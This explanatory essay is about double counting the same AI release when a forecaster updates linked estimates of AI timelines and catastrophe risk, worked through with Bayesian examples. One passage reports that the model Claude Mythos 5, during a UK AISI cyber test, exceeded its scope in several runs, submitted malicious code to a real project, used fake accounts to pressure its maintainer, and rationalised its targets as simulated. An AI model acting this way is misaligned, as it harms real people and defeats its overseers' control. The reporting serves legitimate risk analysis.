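# Counting one AI development twice in linked estimates of timelines and catastrophe risk

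## What does it mean to count one AI release twice?

Double counting means letting the same information change the same estimate more than once. People who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are prone to it because they often hold linked estimates of when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster, and one piece of news can affect both.

Suppose a company releases a new model that does better than a forecaster expected, and the forecaster now thinks advanced AI will arrive sooner. That leaves less time to make such systems safe, so the forecaster raises their estimate of catastrophe risk. Later they think about the release again, find it alarming, and raise the estimate once more. If the release alarmed them only because it suggested advanced AI would arrive sooner, the second increase is unjustified because it counts the same evidence twice.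 Some or all of it may be justified if the release also showed something else, for instance that the new model deceives its users.

Forecasters commonly move their dates and often give good reasons for doing so. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One reason for the change was the release of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had expected that an automated coder would need to manage, four times out of five, tasks that take a person three years, but cut that requirement to one year because of the model's "impressiveness". The post doesn't estimate the risk of catastrophe,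 so the release could be counted twice only later, when a reader uses the new dates to estimate that risk.

### The probabilities involved

*Timelines* are a person's probabilities for when AI of a stated, very high level of ability will arrive, much as a passenger waiting for a late train might give it a 60% chance of coming within ten minutes and a 90% chance within half an hour. Forecasters of AI do not all have the same event in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the first system with particular capabilities, AI taking over AI research, visible takeover by AI, and the death of every human being. If someone's "timeline" is the time until takeover, it is already an estimate of catastrophe, so raising a separate risk figure because of it would count the same thing twice.

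*Catastrophe risk* is the probability that AI causes a disaster of a stated size, usually within a stated period. The probability is generally higher for a less severe disaster or a longer period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10%, as The New Indian Express reported in *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Another researcher could give a higher figure for the whole century without disagreeing with Hubinger.

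A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing, assuming another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of J. Doe, an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000. The probability that Doe died during that year was about 0.9%. Assuming Doe was 75 or older, it was 8.2%, and we can say this without knowing Doe's age. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe, assuming advanced AI arrives in a given period.

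Timelines and conditional risks together give catastrophe risk. With only two periods, early and late, the sum is:

P(catastrophe) = P(early) × P(catastrophe, given early) + P(late) × P(catastrophe, given late)

A release can change this sum in two places. It can shift probability from "late" to "early" (the *timeline route*). It can also change the conditional risks, making advanced AI look more or less dangerous even if the arrival date stays the same (the *direct route*).

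Suppose an insurer learns that J. Doe has grey hair. Doe is now more likely to be old, and so more likely to have died that year. If the insurer then learns Doe's exact age, the grey hair no longer affects the estimate, unless it is a sign of something about Doe's health besides age. Charging Doe once for being old and again for being grey would be a double count. But learning that Doe was in intensive care would change the estimate even if the insurer already knew Doe's age.

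The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a medical test is positive for 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of ten in favour of illness.

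By *Bayes' rule*, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The tutorial *bayes rule odds form* illustrates this with a murder mystery. A detective initially thinks Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, so the odds on Plum are 1 to 2. The detective then learns that the killer used a lead pipe. Plum would have used a pipe 60% of the time if he were the killer, and Scarlet 6% of the time if she were, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds on Plum become 10 to 2, or 5 to 1. If there are no other suspects, the probability that Plum is the killer rises from 1/3 to 5/6.

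If the detective multiplied the odds by ten again for the same pipe, they would rise to 50 to 1, and Plum would look about 98% likely to be guilty. Bayes' rule does not allow this, because someone who already knows for certain that the killer used a pipe gives that fact a probability of 1 whether or not Plum is guilty. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true for a forecaster who has already taken an AI release into account.

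### A definition of double counting

*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) formally defines double counting as part of a calculus called evidence-based subjective logic. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one and are calculated from counts of evidence. With p items for the claim and n against, belief is p/(p+n+2), disbelief is n/(p+n+2) and uncertainty is 2/(p+n+2). Six items for and two against therefore give a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2.

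Combining two opinions means adding up their evidence. Škorić and colleagues define the combination as double counting if the evidence under one opinion depends on the evidence under the other, and they trace that dependence to the observations that produced the evidence. The clearest case is combining an opinion with itself. Six pieces of evidence for a claim and two against it become twelve and four, so belief rises to 0.67 and uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.11, although nobody has observed anything new.

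They also describe a case that is harder to see and closer to the forecaster's. Alice wants to know whether chocolate has medicinal qualities. Bob runs experiments on Monday, runs more on Tuesday, and reports both results. Alice does not fully trust Bob, so she discounts his reports. If she discounts each report separately and then combines them, her uncertainty is 0.345. If she combines them first and discounts once, it is 0.449. Bob's experiments were independent of each other, but when Alice discounts them separately, she uses her own opinion of Bob twice. She uses it as a weight, and few people would think to look for repeated evidence there.

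The definition is too strict for everyday use if taken literally. Škorić and colleagues call two observations independent only if one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Two good medical tests on the same patient fail that condition, because a positive result on one makes illness more likely, which makes a positive result on the other more likely too. A doctor can still use both and multiply their likelihood ratios under Bayes' rule, provided that the tests err independently. This means that among ill patients, and again among healthy ones, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of the other's result. The tests don't err independently when they share a source of error, such as a single contaminated blood sample.

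Reports can also share only part of their evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. They are worth three if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at a correlation of 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. Counting all three in full therefore overstates the evidence wherever there is any correlation, while counting the source only once understates it unless the reports are copies. For opinions that rest on the same observations, *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) recommends averaging rather than adding. Two observers who watched the same process over the same period then end up no surer together than either was alone, which is right if they saw exactly the same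 things but too cautious if one noticed something the other missed.

So the forecaster's second rise may be partly justified. It is unwarranted to the extent that the forecaster already counted the reason for it when moving the date earlier. How much of the rise remains justified depends on the forecaster's conditional risks before and after the release.

Recent commentary shows how easily one event can be described in two ways. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years and added that, taken naively, it points to much shorter timelines. Cotra's two remarks are not a double count, because Cotra may have been describing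 one effect in two ways or may have found the report worrying for some further reason. But a reader who raises their own estimate separately for each remark is assuming that there was a further reason.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same METR report. Its authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they name the report as their biggest single source. They say that *if* such a system is coming in 2027, a pause or a substantial slowdown is urgent, partly because companies are not on track to align it (make it pursue the aims the companies intend). The METR report bears on this argument through the 2027 date. The view that companies are unprepared is a judgement about conditional risk, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what METR found.

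### How this differs from rehearsing an argument

People also use "double counting" for a simpler mistake, which is counting the same evidence again each time a new objection comes up. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it in *One Argument Against An Army*, on the site Read the Sequences. The imaginary country of Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of causing meteor strikes on its cities, for three reasons: the meteors hit cities near the border, the Sylvanian stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and the Sylvanian ambassador was heard muttering about "heavenly vengeance". When someone objects that Sylvania does billions in trade with Freedonia, a Freedonian recites the three reasons and judges that they win, three to one. When someone else objects that Sylvania has no space program, the Freedonian recites the same three reasons, again judges that they win three to one, and becomes more confident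 than before.

If all the arguments weigh the same, the true score by then is three to two against Sylvania. Each objection should have made the Freedonian a little less sure, even though that side was still ahead. Yudkowsky adds that counting *all* the evidence twice would be bad enough, but the Freedonian recounts only one side of it.

The Freedonian could catch the repetition by keeping a list, because the same three grounds come back in the same words each time. A list wouldn't reveal the forecaster's repetition. "Short timelines" and "the new release" would each appear once and sound like different reasons, even though the short timelines are partly based on the release.

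Double-counting is easier when people talk about timelines, because they pass on the conclusion without the evidence. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *broad timelines* gives "short timelines are riskier" as one reason why most people should focus on short timelines. That is a reasonable claim about conditional risk, but it doesn't specify what made anybody's timelines short. Once a forecaster separates "timelines are short" from the evidence for it, that evidence looks unused. To avoid counting it again, the forecaster has to remember what the timeline was based on.

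### Counting a disappointment twice

The error can also make people too calm. The forum post *notes and updates on gpt 5* reports that many people found GPT-5 underwhelming when OpenAI launched it in August 2025, and that some pushed their timelines out. (Its author disagreed, arguing that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4 but that this did not mean progress had stalled.) People who now expected advanced AI later had a reason to lower their estimates of catastrophe risk, since there would be more time to prepare. If they then lowered those estimates again because they thought GPT-5 had shown that the fears were overblown, and their only reason for thinking so was that progress looked slow, they counted the same launch twice.

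Public debate offered plenty of material for this. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* complained that the launch had fed a popular story of inevitable slowdown, which would make preparing for transformative AI seem less urgent even though progress was still rapid. It also quoted David Sacks, the White House AI czar, who suggested shortly after the launch that the world might be in a "best case scenario".

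In the statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks argued that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all the others behind. He said the leading models were instead bunched together and kept overtaking one another. This is a claim about how dangerous advanced AI will be whenever it comes, not just about when it will come, so it belongs to the direct route. The argument has held up poorly, since by METR's estimate Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate by November 2026, and AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. In August 2025, though, someone could have accepted Sacks's argument and also lengthened their timelines without necessarily counting anything twice. They would have double-counted only to the extent that both conclusions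 rested on GPT-5's modest gains.

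## How far should one release move an estimate of catastrophe risk?

A forecaster can avoid counting a release twice by working out its whole effect in a single calculation. They add up early and late arrival as before, but with figures that all take the release into account:

P(catastrophe, given the release) = P(early, given the release) × P(catastrophe, given early arrival and the release) + P(late, given the release) × P(catastrophe, given late arrival and the release)

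With five periods there are five such products to add. The equation follows from the rules of probability and assumes nothing about AI.

Bayes' rule gives the new chance of each period. For early arrival it is:

P(early, given the release) = P(early) × P(the release, given early) ÷ P(the release)

The conditional risks change only if the release also affects the risk of catastrophe directly. If it doesn't, statisticians call the release and the catastrophe *conditionally independent* given the date, as J. Doe's grey hair and death were given Doe's age.

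### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival a 30% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if advanced AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. Their overall estimate is:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16, or 16%

A company then releases a new model. The forecaster thinks a model this good had a 60% chance of appearing by now if advanced AI is coming early, and a 20% chance if it is coming late. The overall chance of the release was therefore 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. Early arrival accounts for 0.18 of that, so its new probability is 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or 56.25%. Late arrival gets the remaining 43.75%. If the release has no bearing on catastrophe except through the date, the new estimate is:

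0.5625 × 0.3 + 0.4375 × 0.1 = 0.2125, or 21.25%

The odds of catastrophe rose from 0.190 to 0.270, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.42. We get the same ratio from the probability of the release, which was 42.5% if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 30% if not.

The release is evidence of catastrophe, which makes it easy to count twice. A forecaster who has already moved to 21.25% may notice, correctly, that they were about 1.42 times as likely to see this release in a world heading for disaster as in one that is not. But their estimate already includes that ratio, and if they multiply the odds by 1.42 again, it rises to 27.7%. The unjustified part of the rise (6.4 percentage points) is then bigger than the justified part (5.25). Counting the release a third time would take them to 35%, which is more than the 30% they would give if they *knew* that advanced AI was coming early.

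They needed to ask whether the release was more likely in a world heading for disaster than in a safe world *with the same arrival date*. In this example it was equally likely in both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the release doesn't justify any further change to the risk estimate.

The same arithmetic applies if the model fails to appear. The chance of that was 40% if advanced AI is coming early and 80% if it is coming late, so the probability of early arrival drops to 17.6% and the risk of catastrophe to 13.5%. A forecaster who counts the model's failure to appear a second time lowers the risk estimate to 11.4%, which is too low.

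### How surprising was the release?

Before anyone knew whether the model would appear, the forecaster's estimate had a 32% chance of rising to 21.25% and a 68% chance of falling to 13.5%. Weighted by their chances, those two outcomes average 16%, which is where the forecaster started. Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in a May 2023 essay why this has to be so. People can often predict which direction new evidence will push them in, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their chances, must cancel out. Otherwise they should have changed their estimate already.

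A forecaster's estimates before a release limit how far it can raise their estimate of catastrophe risk, by any route. The chance that the release happens and a catastrophe follows can't be more than the chance of a catastrophe, which was 16%. Since the release had a 32% chance, the risk after it can be at most 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 50%. If the forecaster had been 90% sure that the model would appear, their estimate could rise to at most 17.8%.

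Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to a sceptic who puts the risk of AI doom at 0.00002% and thinks it more likely than not that a future GPT-6 will be very impressive. If it is, the sceptic's estimate should still be below 0.00004%. If the estimate jumps to 1%, either the jump or the original figure was a mistake.

Carlsmith was suspicious of the original figure, partly from personal experience. In an earlier report, Carlsmith had estimated a 5% risk of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI was built. Carlsmith soon decided this was too low, having expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines smarter than humans.

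So a second rise can be legitimate, because the forecaster may have noticed that a conditional risk was too low all along. But that correction isn't evidence from the release, so they should apply it to their old estimate as well as their new one. If the forecaster in the example decides that the risk given early arrival should have been 40%, the estimate before the release becomes 19% and the estimate after it 26.9%. Someone who compares 26.9% with the old 16% would attribute three points to the release that came from correcting the earlier mistake.

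Carlsmith also passes on an example from the researcher Katja Grace that has the same structure as a change in timelines. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile down. When you get there and see no sign, your risk goes up to 10%. It would be a mistake to raise your estimate to 50%, however frightened you are, unless you have also learned something about the *size* of the waterfall.

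### When a release is also direct evidence

Sometimes a release does provide evidence about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Suppose the company's testers look for signs that the new model deceives its users, and find them. For a given arrival date, the forecaster thinks this finding had a 60% chance if advanced AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 50% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.2.

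The forecaster should apply that ratio to each conditional risk separately. The risk given early arrival rises from 30% to 34.0%, and the risk given late arrival from 10% to 11.8%. If the finding doesn't affect the date, the chances of early and late arrival stay at 56.25% and 43.75%, and the overall risk is 24.3%. (Multiplying the overall odds by 1.2 gives 24.5%, which is close but not quite right, because a ratio that holds within each period needn't hold for the periods combined.)

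If the testers had looked and found nothing, the forecaster should have been reassured. By the same figures, a clean result had a 40% chance in the dangerous worlds and a 50% chance in the safe ones, a ratio of 0.8. The conditional risks would fall to 25.5% and 8.2%, and the overall risk would be 17.9%. That is still above the 16% from before the release, because the news about the date raises the estimate more than the clean result on honesty lowers it. The two effects would cancel if the ratio were about 0.69.

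A forecaster can therefore use one release in both steps, as long as the second step uses only the evidence that the first did not. An estimate of 27.7% could be right, but justifying it would take direct evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.45.

Long periods can make it hard to work out what is left over. Suppose "early" means the next ten years, and the release moves the forecaster's expected date from year nine to year two. The average risk for the early period may then rise, which looks like direct evidence about risk even though only the expected date has changed. Shorter periods would make it clear that the rise comes from the change in date.

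### Ability and conduct in the same test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute runs such tests to assess what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. The results could reasonably affect someone's timelines, but the test also gave new information about how the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting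 it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

A forecaster could change their dates because of what Mythos 5 was able to do, and raise their conditional risks because it ignored its limits, without counting anything twice. They would have to keep evidence about its ability separate from evidence about its willingness. A weaker model might have been just as willing to attack the project without knowing how. If the forecaster was struck that an AI *could* do this, that is evidence about ability, and they should check whether they have already used it to change their dates.

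How much the conduct should count is a harder question. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its justifications for thinking so were invalid. In their replications, the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Still, a forecaster who already expected current models to behave this way, whether or not a catastrophe eventually follows, should change their estimate very little.

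Soon afterwards, Anthropic changed a risk rating based almost entirely on conduct. In its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up AI research inside the company was in line with current trends, which is no reason to change a timeline estimate. But it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The ratings are expressed in words and concern the company's present models, so nobody can turn them into a likelihood ratio for advanced AI.

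### A forecast from 2022

A release that affects a risk estimate only through timelines often moves it less than people expect. Eli Lifland's figures in *Forecasting thread* (2022) illustrate this. Lifland had noticed that surveys asked people about AI risk and about timelines, but apparently never about how the risk depends on the timeline. Lifland posted that question on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 September 2022, along with an answer.

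Lifland's answer gives, for each of five periods, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects) if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in that period. The last column of the table below is invented, on the assumption that a startling release in late 2022 had made Lifland expect AGI much sooner.

| When AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Lifland's chance of that period | Chance after an imagined release |
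|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 5% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 30% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 35% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| **Overall risk** | | **50.45%** | **54.9%** |

The imagined release raises the chance of AGI before 2040 from 37% to 70% and moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2034 (if we spread the probability evenly within each period). But it raises the overall risk by less than 4.5 percentage points. That risk is an average of five numbers between 45% and 65%, so changing the timeline alone cannot move it outside that range.

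If Lifland had then counted the release again, the estimate would have reached 59.3%. That is below the 65% ceiling, so a reader who knew only the ceiling would not notice anything wrong. But reaching 59.3% through timelines alone would have required roughly an 86% chance of AGI between 2025 and 2030 and a 14% chance in the 2030s.

These are old figures, which Lifland called exploratory at the time, and they don't show what Lifland thinks now. The "before 2025" period is over, so anybody who still used the table could not get an estimate above 60%.

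Lifland's risk estimate changes so little from one period to the next because of how Lifland thought things might go well. Lifland gave a 10% chance that making AI safe isn't very hard, in which case the date hardly matters, and a 20% chance that people succeed mostly through hard technical work, where more time would probably help. The last 20% was for success that also depends heavily on governments and companies coordinating to slow down. Lifland wasn't sure extra time would help at all in that case, because the leading companies by then might care less about safety, though there would probably also be more warning signs.

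Metaculus's *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) gives figures that fall more steeply: 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15% for nearly the same five periods, though it doesn't attribute them to a particular forecaster. Combined with Lifland's original chances for each period, these figures give an overall risk of 22%, which rises to 32% with the chances after the imagined release. The same change of dates now adds ten points, and counting it twice would add about twelve more. Double counting causes the largest errors for people who think the risk depends heavily on the date.

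### Does earlier arrival make catastrophe more likely?

Most people who write about AI risk assume that shorter timelines raise the risk, because there would be less time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, sets out the case for this by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, more people have worked on safety, and they know more. MacAskill and Taylor also expect a slower "takeoff" in those worlds, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. They think the best ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch and train stronger ones, and that this works less well if each model is vastly more capable than the last.

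How much an extra year lowers the risk depends on how fast safety research moves. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower that by about one percentage point. McAleese called these estimates very uncertain. If they were right, making every possible arrival date 18 months earlier, about as far as Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for the automated coder in April 2026, would raise the risk by only about 1.5 points.

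Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the risk as falling gradually while safety work continues, and finds that waiting brings little benefit when that work is very slow. Suppose the risk today is 30%. If it falls by a tenth of its value every year, it will be 17.7% in five years. If it falls by a hundredth, it will be 28.5%, so the risk is almost the same whether advanced AI comes now or then. Similarly, someone who thinks the problem is so hard that catastrophe is 95% likely whatever the date has almost no reason to raise that estimate when the date moves closer, though they may have less time left.

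Bostrom also argues that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, although a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If companies did this well, a lot of the useful safety work would happen after AGI arrived, on the systems that needed it, so the arrival date would be a poor guide to how much time there was for safety work.

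There are also reasons to think that advanced AI could be safer if it came earlier. The main reason MacAskill and Taylor give is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Current models first learn from human writing, and so learn a good deal about human values. It might be much harder to teach those values to an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games. If advanced AI comes soon, it will probably descend from today's models. MacAskill and Taylor still think it quite likely that longer timelines are safer overall.

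McAleese adds that waiting could build up a "hardware overhang", a stock of computer chips that would let AI improve suddenly once someone found the right method, and that a war could also make AI more dangerous. *Are short timelines actually bad?* says a later boom in language models might have meant a closer race with China, and argues that global coordination is much harder than coordination within one country. Which years people lose may also matter. If companies had made the easy improvements a decade earlier, they might be progressing more slowly now, and safety researchers would have had capable systems to study for longer.

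The answer can also depend on the type of catastrophe. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance that, if AI does not take over, fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's figures were 24% for the 2027 world, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. MacAskill's were 19.9%, 13.5% and 19.9%. On either set of figures, a forecaster who moves their date from 2045 to 2035 should lower their estimate of this risk, then raise it if they move the date again to 2027. MacAskill and Taylor both thought the risk of other catastrophes, such as wars and pandemics, was lowest in the 2027 world. They describe many of these numbers as guesses, but a forecaster whose definition of catastrophe includes such outcomes can't assume that an earlier date always raises the estimate.

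Much of this debate is about whether society should speed AI up or slow it down, which isn't quite what a forecaster needs to know. MacAskill and Taylor point out that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, advanced AI will both arrive later and take off more slowly. This is a weak argument for delaying AI by law, since a legal delay wouldn't make improvements any harder. But it is a good reason to estimate a higher risk of catastrophe if AI arrives early, because early arrival would be a sign that improvements are easy and takeoff will be faster.

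The forecaster then has to remember that they have already used that sign. Suppose their 30% risk for early arrival combines a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, with a 40% risk, and a 40% chance of a slow one, with a 15% risk. A release then makes improvements look easy, and they raise the chance of a fast takeoff after early arrival to 70%. Their risk for early arrival should rise from 30% to 32.5%. If they raise it to 40% because "takeoff will be fast", they are forgetting that their 30% already included a 60% chance of a fast takeoff.

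### Releases that everyone expected

Suppose Ann believes that AI companies will lose control of their systems, and Ben believes that laws and good engineering will prevent this. Both expected some company to have a model that could do a week's programming unaided by the end of the year. When the model appears, it may shorten both their timelines if they hadn't been certain it would. But if the release was 90% likely on both views, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the release doesn't favor either view. For the ratio to be 1.2, as in the worked example, the release would have to be only 75% likely on Ben's view.

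Ann may have expected such a model sooner than Ben did simply because she has shorter timelines. If so, the release supports her view only because of when it happened. To find out whether it is any other evidence about who is right, they should compare Ann's expectations with those of someone who has her timelines but Ben's optimism.

Some people take this argument much further and say that rival views of AI catastrophe predict the same things until the disaster happens or fails to happen, so no earlier evidence can decide between them. On this view, people who argue about AI disagree about what would cause the catastrophe. Astronomers, by contrast, agree about the physics of an approaching meteor, so they could work out what it would do even if they had never seen one hit a planet.

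That seems too strong. Ann's and Ben's views rest on many smaller claims about how training works, how companies behave under pressure and what governments will do, and they can check some of those now. If Ben thought that safety training would reliably make models respect their limits, the behaviour of Mythos 5 should trouble him more than it troubles Ann, who expected it. If many tests found that models kept to their limits when nobody seemed to be watching, Ann would have to lower her estimate somewhat. Carlsmith remembers overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. The likelihood ratios rule that out, because if a bad test result would raise Ann's estimate, a good one has to lower it, at least a little.

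## How does the second count enter a chain of reasoning?

When people multiply by the same likelihood ratio twice, it is almost always by accident. Typically they reach a conclusion, forget the reasons for it, and later use one of those reasons again.

In logic, someone who has proved that two lines are parallel can safely conclude that they never meet, without remembering the proof or considering anything else they know about the lines. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, calls these principles *detachment* (it doesn't matter how you came to accept the premise) and *locality* (it doesn't matter what else you know). The article, from the early 1990s, is about expert systems, programs that apply the rules of thumb of human specialists. Their designers had carried both principles over from logic to rules that were only probably true, where both can fail.

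In Heckerman's example, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, which makes a burglary more likely. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one. He is now surer that the alarm rang but less worried about burglars, because the earthquake explains the noise. Detachment fails because whether "the alarm rang" is a reason to suspect a burglary depends on how Holmes came to believe it.

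Locality fails too, because the earthquake is a reason to worry less about burglars only if somebody has reported the alarm. Heckerman and Horvitz give numbers for a similar story in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. On a scale where 1 means proof, the telephone call supports a burglary with a strength of 0.8 if the radio has not announced an earthquake, and only 0.1 if it has.

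Whether an earlier date for advanced AI should raise the conditional risk also depends on why the forecaster moved it. If improvements in AI have turned out to be easy, that is a sign of a fast takeoff and so a reason to raise the risk. Correcting a mistake in an old spreadsheet may move the date just as far, but it isn't a reason to raise the risk.

### The Chernobyl reports

Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, imagines someone who hears on the radio that the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant may have killed several thousand people. They doubt the report at first but become more convinced when other stations and the newspapers repeat it. A couple of days later, they become doubtful again after learning that all the reports came from one news-agency story, which relied on a single unconfirmed telephone interview.

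Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance, and any one report of it would double the odds. The first report raises the probability to 18%, and three independent reports raise it to 47%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 18%. Henrion thought that most people could handle this in practice (experiments are less encouraging), but that none of the better-known programs for uncertain reasoning could distinguish independent reports from copies.

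The example is close to what happened. On 29 April, UPI (1986) reported that a Kiev resident had said by telephone that 80 people died immediately and some 2,000 died on the way to hospitals. The next day, according to Mould, Britain's Daily Mirror ran a headline saying 2,000 were feared dead. The initial death toll at the plant was 31.

Other evidence seemed to support the higher figure. Several Western embassies said that Westerners had phoned from Kiev to report up to 3,000 deaths, and one diplomat thought 2,000 was in the same range as rumours from Ukraine. But the Kiev resident had also told UPI that the whole city was discussing the accident, so the callers may have heard the same rumour. Judging how much evidence their calls added would have required asking them how they knew.

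Evidence is sometimes stronger when it is related to earlier evidence. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013) describes two urns, one with two black balls and a white one, the other with two white balls and a black one. You draw balls from one urn without putting any back. If you draw a white ball and then a black one, the black ball doubles the odds that you have the mostly black urn. If you draw two black balls, the second proves that you have the mostly black urn, because the other had only one black ball. Similarly, a model's skill at writing malicious code may worry testers more if they already know that the model deceives them.

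### One reason in two rules

Heckerman was criticising the certainty-factor model. Shortliffe and Buchanan developed it in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. A certainty factor is a number between -1 and 1 that expresses how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion. The model multiplies the factors when one rule leads to another, and adds them and subtracts their product when two rules support the same conclusion.

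Suppose a forecaster wrote down their views about AI as rules of this kind. A new release supports early arrival with a factor of 0.5, and early arrival supports catastrophe with a factor of 0.4. Through this chain, the release supports catastrophe with a factor of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The forecaster also finds the release alarming, so they add a separate rule that goes straight from the release to catastrophe, with a factor of 0.2. The model combines the two:

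0.2 + 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36

Heckerman showed how to turn certainty factors into likelihood ratios. For a positive factor, the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − factor). A factor of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.25, and a factor of 0.36 gives a ratio of 1.5625, which is 1.25 × 1.25. If the forecaster started at 16%, the chain alone would raise the estimate to 19.2%, and both rules together would raise it to 22.9%.

The forecaster should have stopped at 19.2% unless the release was alarming for some reason besides the date. The certainty-factor model gives 0.36 either way, because it stores the strength of each rule but not the reason for it. The same error occurs with good news. Two rules that each count against catastrophe with a factor of -0.2 combine to -0.36, which would lower the forecaster's estimate to 10.9%, while one rule alone would lower it to 13.2%.

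The formula for combining two rules assumes that their evidence is conditionally independent given whether the catastrophe happens. That can't be true here, because both rules start from the same uncertain event, the release. The formula for a chain assumes that the release and the catastrophe are conditionally independent given the date. A forecaster who adds the separate rule rejects that assumption.

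Most people never write their beliefs down as rules, which makes it harder to see where the same reason comes back.

### Judging the direct effect with the new date in mind

Suppose the forecaster from the earlier example has moved from 16% to 21.25% because the release shifted their timelines. To find out whether it was alarming in any other way, they ask themselves how worried it makes them, but that question is hard to answer without thinking about the date. If they read that the new model wrote much of the code for its successor, they may feel newly alarmed. But if the same news would hardly bother them in a world where advanced AI was still forty years away, they are mostly reacting to the date again.

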